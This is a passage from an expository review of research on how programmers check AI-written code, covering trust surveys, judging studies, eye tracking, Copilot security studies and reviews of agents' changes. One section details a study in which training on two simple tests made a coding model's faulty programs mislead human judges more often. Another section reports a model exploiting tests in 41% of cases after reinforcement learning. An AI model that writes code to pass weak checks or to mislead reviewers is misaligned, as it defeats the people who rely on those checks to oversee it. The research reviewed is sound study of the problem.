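In the Codex study, people with better answers reported less trust, but one result in *CentaurEval* hints at the opposite pattern. Of the 15 participants who performed best, 12 said that the AI had suggested a fundamentally different approach to a problem, compared with 11 of the other 30. This measures how people used the assistant rather than how much they trusted it, and strong programmers may be better at getting good ideas out of it. Still, it weakens the case for a general rule that relying on an assistant goes with worse code.

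### Confidence in one's own checking

In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 written accounts from a 2025 survey of researchers who write code, most of them at American universities. Each researcher described one task they had used AI for and how they had decided whether the result was acceptable. They then rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence that they could do the task without AI, that the tool could do it, and that they could evaluate the tool's output.

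Confidence in the evaluation had little to do with the checks people described. Its correlation with the number of different checks was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Information about which of the five most common checks someone mentioned, such as running or reading the code, did not significantly improve the prediction of this confidence either. Confidence in the evaluation was more strongly correlated with confidence in the tool (0.33) and confidence in doing the task alone (0.30).

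Those two correlations are modest, each accounting for roughly a tenth of the variation in people's ratings. They are interesting mainly because the correlations with the checks are much weaker. They also don't seem to come from some people giving high ratings to everything, since confidence in the tool and confidence in oneself were almost uncorrelated (0.02).

O'Brien and colleagues give two explanations and say they can't tell from their data which is right. People may trust the tool instead of checking its work. Or the written accounts may not be detailed enough to show what people did, since someone who wrote "I ran it" may also have compared the output carefully with what they expected. The wording of the question suggests a third explanation. The question was about evaluating the tool's output in the course of normal work, but some people may have rated their general ability, which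 need not correlate with the checks they made on one occasion.

After adjusting for programming experience, people were 0.24 points more confident when the task was to make a chart and 0.30 points less confident when it was to fix an error. This makes sense if they can see whether a chart looks right but can't easily see whether a repair has broken something else. More experienced programmers were more confident in their own evaluations and in their ability to do the task alone, but not in the tool. According to the fitted trend, people with less than about four years of programming experience had more confidence in the tool than in themselves, while those with more experience had more confidence in themselves.

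The survey had no scores from hidden tests, and nobody examined the code, so a confident scientist may have been right every time. The survey therefore can't establish overconfidence in any of the three senses, though it can show that confidence doesn't reliably indicate how much checking a scientist did.

A study of beginners has the same limit. In *Beyond Correctness*, Shakiba and Chaffey (2026) analysed journals in which 145 first-year software engineering students at the University of Sydney recorded 962 exchanges with AI tools. The students rated 82.2% of the outputs as perfect, 17.3% as having minor flaws and five outputs as having major errors. On a five-point scale, a student's confidence in judging an output's accuracy was on average 0.43 points lower when they saw minor flaws than when they saw none.

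The students were thus surest of their judgment when they noticed nothing wrong. That would be dangerous if many of the "perfect" outputs contained faults, but the researchers did not check the outputs independently. The 82.2% may also overstate how often students thought an output was perfect, because ticking "perfect" spared them from describing what they had done about a flaw. The comparison within students covers only the 25 who used both the "perfect" and "minor flaws" ratings. The course also emphasised design and used little conventional programming. Many of the outputs concerned requirements, user stories or screen layouts, which a test suite could not simply have marked as right or wrong.

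## Judging a finished program against hidden tests

Shakiba and Chaffey's students called most of their AI outputs perfect, but nobody checked how many really were. A judging study avoids that problem because the researchers already know which programs are correct and can count wrong acceptances. They can also show the same program to several people and make sure everyone sees enough faulty code, whereas in a submission study one participant may get three bad suggestions and another none.

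The design is less realistic, though. Judges never have to use or maintain the program, so a wrong acceptance has little consequence for them. The researchers also choose what share of the programs is faulty. If half are faulty, judges have good reason to be more suspicious than they would be of an assistant that is usually right.

METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reduced this problem by having the software's own maintainers review the AI-written patches. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had adopted. According to The Decoder, they didn't know which patches came from people. They approved only 68% of the human-written patches, though they may have been stricter because their decisions were hypothetical. Without this comparison, all the rejections of AI-written patches would have looked like faults in the patches.

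### A model trained to pass two easy tests

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a training method in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce answers that would get higher ratings. The developers want correct answers, but people with limited time can only reward answers that look correct to them. Wen and colleagues tested whether training of this kind makes wrong answers more convincing. They ran the programming part of the experiment in four steps:

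1. They took DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small model with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and trained it to imitate reference solutions from APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems. This gave them the starting model.
2. They had the model write programs for about 2,200 problems. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the problem's two simplest tests and 0 if it did not. The simplest tests were those that the most programs from the starting model passed.
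3. They repeatedly adjusted the model to make rewarded programs more likely, which gave them the trained model.
4. They had people judge programs from both models on 250 problems, without saying which model had written which program.

The judges were ten college students who studied computer science or electronic engineering and had experience in Python. Wen and colleagues had hired 20 people and given each ten practice programs. They dropped those who cheated, for instance by handing in answers in ChatGPT's style, or were very careless. The remaining judges had ten minutes to test each program, and the interface stopped them from copying the code into a chatbot. No judge saw the same problem twice.

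Judges rated their confidence that the program was correct at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and any rating above 50% counted as acceptance. A program counted as correct if it passed every hidden test.

| | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgments, of all programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong acceptances, of faulty programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

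Judges approved 14.3 percentage points more of the trained model's programs, although hardly any more of them were correct. Their error rate rose by almost the same amount. If the share of correct programs stayed constant, nearly all the additional approvals must have gone to faulty programs, while judges rejected correct programs about as often as before. The training thus specifically made judges worse at catching faults.

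The figures for wrong acceptances cover only problems that both models got wrong, so they compare two faulty programs for the same problem. This is a good design choice. Without it, the trained model might have looked more misleading merely because it failed on harder problems, where faults are difficult to see in any program.

### Why the faulty programs were convincing

Wen and colleagues examined the programs and the judges' comments, and describe three differences between the two models.

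The trained model's faulty programs often passed every test a judge wrote, usually three to five, while the starting model's faulty programs typically failed the first. The training never used the judges' tests, but its reward was based on small, simple inputs, which people also tend to use when testing. One problem in the judges' interface asks for the cheapest set of books that raises a reader's knowledge of several subjects to a required level. A judge might test a program with two books. A program that checked only single books and the full set would pass, because there are no other purchases to consider. With ten books, it would miss most of the combinations.

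The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read. They had more branching paths and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that each handle part of a task. In one pair of faulty programs, the starting model had put the main decision in a function called `check`, where the judges easily found the mistake. The trained model wrote nested loops and conditions with no helper function. The judges resorted to testing its program, which passed all of their tests but only 26.8% of the hidden tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program.

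Not all the published pairs are like that example. In two others, the trained model's program scored higher on the hidden tests than the starting model's (26.8% against 0%, and 44.7% against 34.2%), but it was still wrong and misled the judge.

The trained model made fewer of the mistakes that judges look for first. In one problem, a cinema clerk has to give change to a queue of customers. The starting model's program looked at the banknotes of the previous two customers without checking that there were two, and the judges spotted this quickly. The trained model's program included that check. It was wrong for other reasons but still passed all five tests that a judge wrote.

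The paper's title refers to models that "learn to mislead", but the programming task did not require a model to represent its judges or intend to deceive them. Training that only made obvious faults rarer could have much the same effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model writes 100 faulty programs, of which 70 fail simple tests and 30 pass. Judges accept 10% of those that fail and 80% of those that pass, so they wrongly accept 7 + 24 = 31 programs. After training, 50 of the model's 100 faulty programs pass simple tests. With the same acceptance rates, judges now wrongly accept 5 + 40 = 45 programs.

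These invented rates of 31% and 45% are close to the real ones, even though the judges in the example became no more trusting and no less careful. Researchers could test this explanation by giving judges only the starting model's faulty programs that pass the two simplest tests. If people accepted these as often as the trained model's programs, the filtering would explain the result. If they accepted them less often, the tangled code would probably be adding to the effect.

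### The judges did not check less

Judges spent 18 seconds longer on average on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, and more varied ones. They made more mistakes even though they checked at least as much as before by every measure the researchers took. These results suggest that the rise in wrong acceptances did not happen because people stopped checking, for example because the programs looked more professional.

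Effort may still make a difference. Judges used 90% of the available ten minutes on the starting model's programs and 93% on the trained model's, so they had little time left. Tangled programs also take longer to check to the same standard, so judges who spend only slightly more time on code that is much harder to read may understand less of it. These averages cover all programs, so they don't show whether judges spent less time on the ones they wrongly accepted.

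*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* compares how long people took to accept or reject short statements about code (assertions) instead of whole programs. When an assertion was wrong, people who accepted it took 97 seconds on average and people who rejected it took 123. When an assertion was right, the times barely differed, at 103 seconds for those who accepted it and 108 for those who rejected it.

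The hasty judges may have missed the faults because they spent less time, but finding a fault can also make judging take longer. The researchers asked ten other developers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. Developers thought an assertion was wrong in 29 cases. In 18 of these, they worked through an example that would break it, and in 14 of those 18 they were confirming a suspicion they already had. Someone who suspects nothing has no suspicion to check and finishes sooner. The extra 26 seconds may therefore be partly a result of suspicion, in which case making everyone spend 26 seconds longer would help less than the gap suggests.

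The same study shows how simple cases can conceal a fault. One function returns the numbers that two lists have in common, without repeats. A wrong assertion about the function keeps repeats from the first list. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the assertion requires 1, 1, but the function correctly returns 1. The assertion agrees with both examples in the function's documentation because the first list in each has no repeats. Only 10% of participants recognized that this assertion was wrong, while 92% recognized the correct assertion for the same function.

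Another function, which deals with matching brackets, showed the opposite pattern, with 82% recognizing the wrong assertion and only 18% the correct one. Each percentage comes from roughly 14 answers, so the figures are imprecise, but the contrast is too large to ignore. A judging study with only a handful of programs could find almost any rate of wrong acceptances, depending on which programs the researchers chose. Wen and colleagues' study is much less vulnerable to this because it used 250 problems.

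### How much the result can support

Wen and colleagues trained the programming model without human feedback because they had no large collection of human judgments of programs. Based on their pilot study, they used the two simplest tests as a substitute. To support this choice, they report that the substitute had a correlation of 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, only slightly below the correlation between two judges (0.63). The true result on the full test suite correlated less well with the judges' verdicts (0.49).

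Those figures make the substitute a reasonable predictor of whether a judge will accept a program. They don't show that training on real human ratings would have had the same effect. A person rating programs might mark down code they could not follow, whereas the two tests didn't reward readable code.

The researchers also trained a model on the full test suite and had people judge its programs for 160 of the problems. More of these programs were correct. Wrong acceptances rose much less than under the two-test reward, and judges' confidence better predicted whether they were right. This points to the weak reward as the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general. Developers who train coding models on thorough tests should expect less of this problem, but the benchmark audits described earlier found that many test suites are less thorough than they appear.

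The study had only ten judges, and nine of them made more mistakes with the trained model's programs. A paired t-test, which compares each judge's two error rates, gives a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. A sign test, which counts how many judges got worse but not by how much, gives about 0.02, so the result is somewhat more robust than it appears from the published p-value. Neither test accounts for the chance involved in using programs from only one starting model and one trained model. A second training run or a larger model might have produced programs with different faults.

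The payment rule is a further complication. Judges earned the following for each program:

| Judge's answer | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage people from answering "unsure", and their payment rule does so strongly. A judge who thinks a program has an even chance of being correct can expect to earn $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by answering "unsure". Claiming certainty has the highest expected payment whatever the judge believes. The researchers acknowledge that, for this reason, the confidence ratings aren't true probabilities.

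The same payment rule applied to programs from both models, so it can't have produced the difference alone, but it may have enlarged it. A judge who still felt uneasy after seeing a program pass four tests stood to earn more by accepting it than by reporting the doubt, and the trained model wrote more programs that put judges in this position. In ordinary work, the same person could have asked a colleague or kept testing. But judges did not simply maximize their pay, since most of the additional wrong acceptances came with 75% confidence rather than 100%.

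The hidden suite probably contributed little error. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), an AI agent searched for faults in 20,375 programs that had passed the official tests for their problems, and it proved 589 (2.9%) wrong. Five agents together found 906. If the APPS tests miss faults at a similar rate, a few judges were right to reject programs that counted as correct. This effect is small compared with the 14-point rise, and it does not change the rate of wrong acceptances, which covers only programs that failed a hidden test.

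### Bugs in the training code

The main published criticism concerns the training rather than the judging. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-ran part of the training and inspected the code. Most of their objections apply to the other half of the original study, in which a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. In that half, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose after training from 41.0% to 65.1% with one type of reward, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other.

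Chandna and colleagues found that the system that scored the answers during training had no access to the stories. The model being trained was given only the beginning of each one, and they estimated that almost nine in ten questions couldn't be answered from that. A model in this position can learn to sound correct but not to answer correctly. When they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and changed the instructions, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. They tested only one of the two rewards and did not repeat the experiment with human judges.

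The programming task had milder problems of the same kind. The training code cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens (words or pieces of words). Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged the model to write dense code, which would be harder for people to read. They say they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect on programming.

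The comparison with the full test suite supports that view. The model trained on all the tests presumably worked under the same limits, yet its programs misled the judges much less often. If cut-off descriptions were the main cause, both trained models should have misled them about equally often. The limits remain a plausible reason for the less readable code, so Wen and colleagues' account of unreadable programs is less secure than their finding about simple tests.

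Chandna and colleagues also measured the starting model's accuracy, which was 35%. Training hardly changed it, so someone who rejected every program unread would have been wrong about 35% of the time. The actual judges were wrong on 45.7% of the trained model's programs. They couldn't have known how few were correct, but the comparison suggests that ten minutes of checking achieved little.

In a reply printed with the critique, the original researchers say that they built flaws into the reward on purpose, to imitate supervisors with too little time or information. They say they never rewarded the model for deceiving people or instructed it to, and they stand by their description of the result as unintended. They add that training software commonly cuts off long inputs. The critics answer that the paper never mentioned these limits and presented the training as standard practice.

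Later papers still cite the study for the general claim that models trained with human feedback learn to mislead evaluators. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes it this way and calls it the closest earlier result to its own. This summary combines two halves of the study that have different weaknesses. Human judgments shaped the rewards in the question-answering half, but its training was badly flawed. The programming half has held up better, but its reward came from two tests, not from people.

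### Later evidence

No published study appears to have repeated the judging experiment with programs from a 2026 model. Newer work does support parts of the account.

Studies without human judges support the claim that training can raise a score without improving the code. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers fine-tuned small models and then trained them by reinforcement learning in an environment where they could cheat on the tests. On a separate set of programming problems, one coding model's rate of exploiting the tests rose from 4% to 41%. This failure is cruder than the one Wen and colleagues describe, and a person reading the code might catch it more easily.

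Programs written by a model with no special training can also pass their users' tests and fail hidden ones. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026), 72 people wrote a Python function with ChatGPT. Each participant wrote at least five tests and confirmed that the code passed them before submitting it. The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on the submitted code. Participants who were not required to spell out the rules the code must obey overestimated its correctness by about 23 percentage points.

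Some of that gap comes from the tasks. One asks for meeting times within "typical working hours" without giving the hours, and Onagh and Nayebi based some of their hidden tests on plausible rules that the task left unstated. A participant could therefore be wrong about the score without missing a fault in the code. Judges in Wen and colleagues' study had full problem descriptions, so they had less reason to guess.

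Beginners may have trouble understanding AI-written code before they get to testing it. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 32 students in a first programming course to predict what correct and faulty AI-written functions would return. For each task, students first read the description and gave the result that a correct program should produce for three inputs. They then read the code and gave the result it would actually produce. The students succeeded on only 32.5% of the 160 tasks.

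Asking for both predictions shows where a student's understanding fails, which a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" can't do. In one problem, the function should reverse each word in a list and then sort the list. For "cat" and "dog" the right result is "god", "tac". The faulty version reverses the words again at the end and returns "dog", "cat". A student who answers "god", "tac" both times has understood the task but assumed that the code does it. Zi and colleagues list this automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's output is right, among the students' main difficulties, along with unfamiliar Python and, for some, reading in a second language. The functions came from Code Llama, an older model, but its age matters less here because the researchers chose which functions were faulty.

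If unreadable code makes checking harder, developers could train models to write code that is easier to check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) trains a second model to rewrite a finished solution to make it easier to verify, without changing its answer. The paper leaves tests with human readers to future work, so it is unknown whether people would accept fewer wrong solutions.

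AI models now judge programs too. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), three Claude 5.5 models reviewed patches for Django, a Python web framework, including 55 that looked plausible but failed a strengthened set of tests. At every setting, the models wrongly accepted far more patches than they wrongly rejected, although overly strict tests seem to explain part of the difference. All three accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low effort. The human studies only recorded how long people spent. Here the researchers set the effort and compared the same model on the same patches, so they could attribute the improvement to effort, at least for AI reviewers.

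## What programmers checked before accepting

Researchers can set an AI reviewer's effort in advance, but they usually have to work out afterwards how much a person checked. Running a test leaves a clear record, while reading leaves almost none. A programmer who looks at a function for a minute may be following its logic or thinking about something else.

### How researchers record checking

Most studies combine several kinds of record, because each one misses something:

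| Record | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Screen recording | Everything on the screen, in order | Silent reasoning |
| Log of accepted suggestions | When a suggestion entered the file | Later checks, and suggestions that people retyped |
| Edit distance | How far the final code differs from the suggestion | Whether the changes fixed anything |
| Tests written | Which behaviour the programmer tried out | Careful reading |
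| Prompts | What the programmer asked the assistant about | Concerns they kept to themselves |
| Eye tracking | Which words they looked at, and for how long | Whether they understood them |
| Time | How long a step took | What they did during it |

Edit distance is the number of small changes, such as adding or deleting a character, needed to turn one text into another. Researchers usually adjust it for length, so that 0 means the texts are identical and 1 means they have nothing in common.

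Logs of accepted suggestions can make careful programmers look careless, because they show a quick acceptance but not the intention to check the code later. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) had 21 programmers watch recordings of their own Copilot sessions and label what they had been doing in each of 3,137 short segments. One label, "deferring thought for later", covers accepting a suggestion without fully verifying it but planning to do so afterwards. Some people might accept a suggestion just to read it in the editor's usual colours, because Copilot displayed its suggestions in grey. When Copilot offered one line at a time, they might accept several lines and then judge them together.

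Programmers who accept code intending to check it later may never do so. A participant in the Codex study by Perry and colleagues said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now".

The labels also give an estimate of how long checking takes. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the programmers spent 38% of their time thinking about or verifying suggestions, testing or debugging, and editing code. Some of that is work they would have done without an assistant. But each segment could have only one label, and typing took priority, so if someone checked a suggestion and then wrote new code in the same segment, the checking went uncounted.

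### Eye tracking

Tang and colleagues tracked the gaze of 28 people, most of them students, who were repairing faulty Copilot code in three small Java projects. A camera sampled their gaze 60 times a second, and software matched each point to a word in the code. The researchers counted a fixation when someone's gaze rested on the same word for more than 200 milliseconds. They also logged actions in the editor, such as running the program or jumping to a function's definition.

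Half of the participants, chosen at random, were told that Copilot had written the code. Of the 14 who were not told, 11 said afterwards that they had not realized it. The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% for the other group (p = 0.04). The informed group also spent more time on fixations (254 seconds per task, compared with 207) and reported making more effort.

Because people were assigned to groups at random, knowing where the code came from probably did help them fix it. The informed group looked at the code longer, but they also seemed to use Copilot more for the repairs, and either could have helped. The results don't show how much people check code in ordinary work, since the researchers had told everyone to look for faults.

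Gaze data can also be hard to interpret. The researchers conclude that informed participants paid more attention to the comments, which had served as Copilot's instructions. But the paper reports that this group had a higher ratio of time on code to time on comments, which would mean the opposite. The ratio may be upside down, since the printed value of 0.233 would mean that people spent over four times as long on the comments as on the code.

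### Edits and tests in the Codex study

Perry and colleagues logged every request to the assistant, every response and every time a participant copied a response into their code.

The logs of copied code missed much of the assistant's influence. On the task of opening files in one folder only, participants copied about 5% of the assistant's responses. At an average of 4.6 requests per task, that is only about eight copies among 33 people. But the screen recordings showed that the assistant had contributed to link mistakes by about 24 of them, so many must have adapted or retyped its code.

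The researchers measured the edit distance between each answer and the assistant's closest response. About 27 of the assisted group's 31 secure answers (87%) had required significant edits. Partially secure and insecure answers ranged from near copies of the assistant's response to very different code.

This assistant often produced insecure code, and a secure answer then had to differ from its output, however the participant wrote or checked it. A participant who ignored the assistant and wrote a secure function from memory would also have a large edit distance. Some insecure answers were heavily edited too. A large edit distance is therefore poor evidence that editing made an answer secure or that the participant looked for security flaws.

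Three participants' sessions show more clearly what went wrong. Participant 1008 asked for a function to sign a message and received one that worked but was insecure. It was also missing a line that loads a library. The participant worked out the missing line from the error messages, wrote tests, saw them pass and submitted the function. A natural test for such a function looks like this:

```python
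signature = sign(message, private_key)
assert verify(message, signature, public_key)
```

The usual flaw in this task was a poor source of random numbers. The test passes whether the source is good or bad, so running it on a thousand messages would take more effort but reveal nothing more about the randomness.

Participant 1045 was writing the C function that turns a number into text. The assistant first answered in JavaScript, then in C but without commas, and finally with a version that gave the right output. The participant tested at each stage and caught the wrong language and the missing commas, but testing did not reveal that the function reserved too little memory. C marks the end of a piece of text with an extra zero byte, so "7,000,000" has nine characters but needs ten bytes. If a program reserves only nine, it writes the last byte out of bounds, which often does no visible harm,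 so the output looks correct. The function also contained an integer overflow and ignored error codes from the library.

The AI assistant gave Participant 1010 encryption code that produced the encrypted text but didn't return its authentication tag, a short value used to check whether anyone has tampered with the message. The participant assumed that no tag was needed because the code didn't return one.

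Counting their tests would make participants 1008 and 1045 look careful, but they checked only whether their code worked, not whether it was secure. Checking security doesn't always take much more effort. In the folder task, trying a path that contains ".." takes no longer than trying an ordinary file name, but the programmer has to know to try it. The difference between these two kinds of check also helps explain why the judges in Wen and colleagues' study accepted more faulty programs even though they didn't check less.

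### Where the bugs in *Lost at C* came from

Sandoval and colleagues recorded which suggestions students accepted and saved a copy of each student's file every 60 seconds. A program then matched the accepted suggestions to passages in the final file, allowing for edits. The researchers used these matches to trace the 564 security bugs in the assisted group's code.

| Origin | Share of code | Share of bugs |
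|---|---|---|
| Written by the student | 60% | 63% |
| Suggestion, unchanged | 16% | 16% |
| Suggestion, modified by the student | 18% | 20% |

Students wrote most of the code and most of the bugs. Per line, accepted suggestions contained about as many bugs as the students' own work. Suggestions that students modified had slightly more than their share of bugs, which suggests that students were not good at removing flaws from them. Sandoval and colleagues note that students changed things such as variable names, which might leave the bug in place. Students may also have done most of their editing on the hardest functions, where bugs were more likely.

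Final code could count as matching a suggestion even if up to half the text had changed. If a student read a suggestion and then typed something similar, the code could count as the student's own. The figures are therefore good evidence of where the text came from, but weaker evidence of whether the idea behind a bug came from the student or the AI.

The researchers followed one bug in more detail. When a student's function adds an item to the shopping list, it receives the memory address of the item's name. It can store that address or make its own copy of the name:

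```c
new_item->item_name = item_name;          /* stores the address */
new_item->item_name = strdup(item_name);  /* stores a copy */
```

The first version works as long as the original name stays in memory. If another part of the program later releases that memory, the list still points to it, and the program may read whatever is stored there next. This is a use-after-free bug (CWE-416). A test that adds an item with a fixed name and immediately prints the list would not reveal it.

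The study lists 24 assisted students who had this bug in their final file. Their records add up to 230 suggestions containing the bug, of which they accepted 53 (23%). For 17 students, the bug first appeared in a suggestion. The other seven wrote it first, and the assistant then suggested it to five of them. A model that continues existing code tends to repeat the patterns in that code, so a bug that a student overlooks once can reappear in later suggestions and look consistent with the rest of the file.

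The students rejected the other 177 faulty suggestions, but they didn't necessarily notice the bug, because continuing to type counted as a rejection. One student received 69 suggestions with the bug, accepted five and still had it in four places at the end. Another accepted ten and had the bug in five places at the end. The students may have fixed some of the missing bugs on purpose and removed others while rewriting the function for a different reason.

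Seven students had more copies of the bug in their final file than they had accepted, so they must have written or copied some themselves. Four of the seven had accepted no faulty suggestions. The list leaves out anyone who found and removed every copy, so it can't show how often students caught the bug.

### Prompts as evidence of attention

Requests to an assistant can show what a programmer was thinking about. In the Codex study, all participants knew the problems were related to security, but only 1.0% of requests mentioned security or safety. The paper reports that 4.3% of users made such a request. That figure appears to be two of all 47 participants, 14 of whom had no assistant. Two of the 33 who had one would be 6%.

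Mousavi and colleagues found much the same among professional developers, who also knew that security would count. Seven of the 44 mentioned security to Copilot, but five of those had copied a sentence from the task description that asked for a way to "securely connect to the server". Copying the task is weak evidence of attention to security, so only two developers clearly raised it on their own.

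One of the two, participant C9, finished a working version of the Gmail task and asked Copilot to review it for security. Copilot's recommendations included storing login data in encrypted form, but C9 ended the task without making that change. The other, participant D6, told Copilot to act as a security expert on the encrypted-connection task. The first answer still contained all three mistakes the reviewers were looking for, including accepting any certificate. When D6 asked it to double-check the security, Copilot corrected the certificate problem. The final program still failed to check the server's name, as did everyone else's.

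*From Preventive to Reactive* looks more closely at what people do when nobody asks for security. Its researchers interviewed the 15 engineers about how they handled security, and 14 of them then did a coding task with the Gemini agent. They could choose to add a feature, set up a new project or fix a bug, and none of the instructions mentioned security.

None of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, even though they had just been discussing it. (One passage in the paper says that 12 of the 14 left it out, but the abstract and several other passages say that nobody included it.) Two engineers went on to find security problems that the task had not mentioned:

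- Participant P10 was adding a feature that lets users edit their profiles. She noticed that the agent's code took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could edit another person's profile by sending that person's ID. She found this by reading the code.
- Participant P12 was fixing a function that could mix up files when two people uploaded them at the same time. After the first fix, he asked the agent whether any security concerns remained. It pointed out that attackers could overload the service, which he had not considered.

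The other 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities. Several engineers had said in the interviews that they read and test AI-written code before using it, so what people say about their checking may not be reliable evidence of what they do. But the sessions were unpaid and nobody was going to use the code. One engineer said he was satisfied with the result for the study but wouldn't be in his job.

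These prompts are good evidence that programmers rarely ask an assistant for secure code, even when they know that security matters. They are weaker evidence of how programmers check code overall, since P10 found a serious flaw without mentioning security in her first prompt, and C9 asked for a security review but then ignored it.

### Reviewing agents' larger changes

An agent can change many files at once, so the programmer has much more to check than a single suggested line of code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents in August and September 2026. When reviewing an agent's code, 63% compared it with the requirements, 56% inspected the diff (the display of changed lines) and 38% relied on automated tests. Only 21% relied on another developer and 12% on another AI tool.

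Fifty-five percent of the programmers found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Most (69%) said that reading line by line could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

These are self-reports from volunteers, who may overstate how carefully they review. The survey also had no hidden score, so it can't show whether people who inspected diffs accepted less faulty code.

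Tests may save less effort than they appear to. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out that developers rarely write tests before they prompt an AI tool, and that the tests are generated along with the code. If an agent misunderstands the task, its tests may contain the same misunderstanding, so someone still has to read them to check.

Reviewers also look for different things. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) compared core developers, who do much of a project's work, with occasional contributors. Core developers participated slightly more in discussions of agents' changes and more often raised alternative solutions, while occasional contributors tended to comment on how the code was organized. When either group modified an agent's code, they commonly restructured it without changing what it does, which is called refactoring. As in *Lost at C*, many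 edits may therefore have little to do with finding faults.

Baumann and colleagues used records of real sessions, which avoid the problems of self-reports. They found that 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the developers' saved changes, and that developers deleted about 30%. When the agent wrote nearly everything, 65% of its code was kept, compared with 56% when the agent and the developer shared the writing. The researchers say the higher figure could mean that the agent's code was better or that developers examined it less. Only a separate measure of the code's quality could show which explanation is right.

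Developers also corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 46% of their turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. They were not accepting everything, but their complaints covered only the problems they noticed, and they could still have missed serious flaws.

Agents also ask permission for actions such as running a command or reading a private file. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of people who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of everyone else. The difference was not significant. People who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this than those who did not (70% compared with 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

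Scores from hidden tests and security audits of the finished code may not reflect these decisions at all. If an agent reads a file of passwords while fixing a bug, the fix may still pass every test and audit.

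## Telling misplaced trust from missing knowledge

When a programmer submits faulty code that an AI assistant helped to write, it is tempting to conclude that they trusted the assistant too much. But a bad hidden score shows only that the code was bad. The conclusion about trust needs five premises, and each has a rival explanation:

| Premise | Rival explanation | What could separate them |
|---|---|---|
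| The code was faulty by a fair standard | The researchers required something that the task did not | Scoring by both a strict and a lenient standard |
| The programmer accepted the fault from the assistant | They made the same mistake themselves | Logs of suggestions, or a planted flaw |
| They believed the code was sound | They knew it was weak, or did not care | Asking what they believe, and raising the stakes |
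| They believed it because the assistant wrote it | They would have accepted the same code from anywhere | Offering the same code under different labels |
| They could have found the fault | They lacked the knowledge | A control group, or a direct request to fix it |

### Faults that the task never mentioned

People can't have trusted code to do something they never wanted it to do. The disputed null-pointer checks in *Lost at C* are therefore poor evidence about trust, since a student who left them out may have disagreed with the researchers about whose responsibility they were. The function that wrote too much text into memory is better evidence, because the file stated the limit and anyone who typed a long item name could exceed it.

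Mousavi and colleagues told developers that security would count in their encrypted-connection task, but developers could still disagree about which options that covered. It is fair to treat a missing check of the server's name as a fault, because the connection is of little use without it. Allowing an outdated version of the encryption protocol is more debatable as a fault, because some programs still have to reach old servers.

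Researchers could settle such cases by showing independent experts only the task description and asking them which faults a competent programmer should avoid. They could also publish the results with and without the disputed faults.

### Programmers who were not asked for security

Programmers may leave out security because nobody asked for it. Researchers at the University of Bonn began a series of experiments on this years before AI coding assistants became common. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues had 20 computer science students write the registration code for a university social network. They told half the students to store users' passwords securely and told the rest that the study was about how usable certain programming tools were.

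A secure program stores a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is impractical to reverse, instead of the password itself. Before hashing, it adds a random value called a salt, so that two people with the same password get different hashes. Seven of the ten students who had been asked for security at least hashed the passwords. The ten who had not been asked all stored them as plain text.

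Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018), in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, extended the experiment to 40 students. Twelve of the 20 who received the security instruction hashed the passwords, and none of the 20 without it did. Those 20 explained themselves as follows:

| Explanation | Students |
|---|---|
| Did not know that hashing and salting mattered | 8 |
| Cared more about making the program work | 3 |
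| Knew that security was needed but gave no reason for leaving it out | 3 |
| Said that it was not part of the task | 2 |
| Tried to add it and failed | 2 |
| Thought the passwords were already secure | 2 |

Only two of the 20 students believed their code was secure, so false belief can explain at most two of the failures. None of these students had an AI assistant. If they had copied the same plain-text storage from one, their hidden scores would have been just as bad, and a researcher who saw only the scores might have blamed the assistant for all 20.

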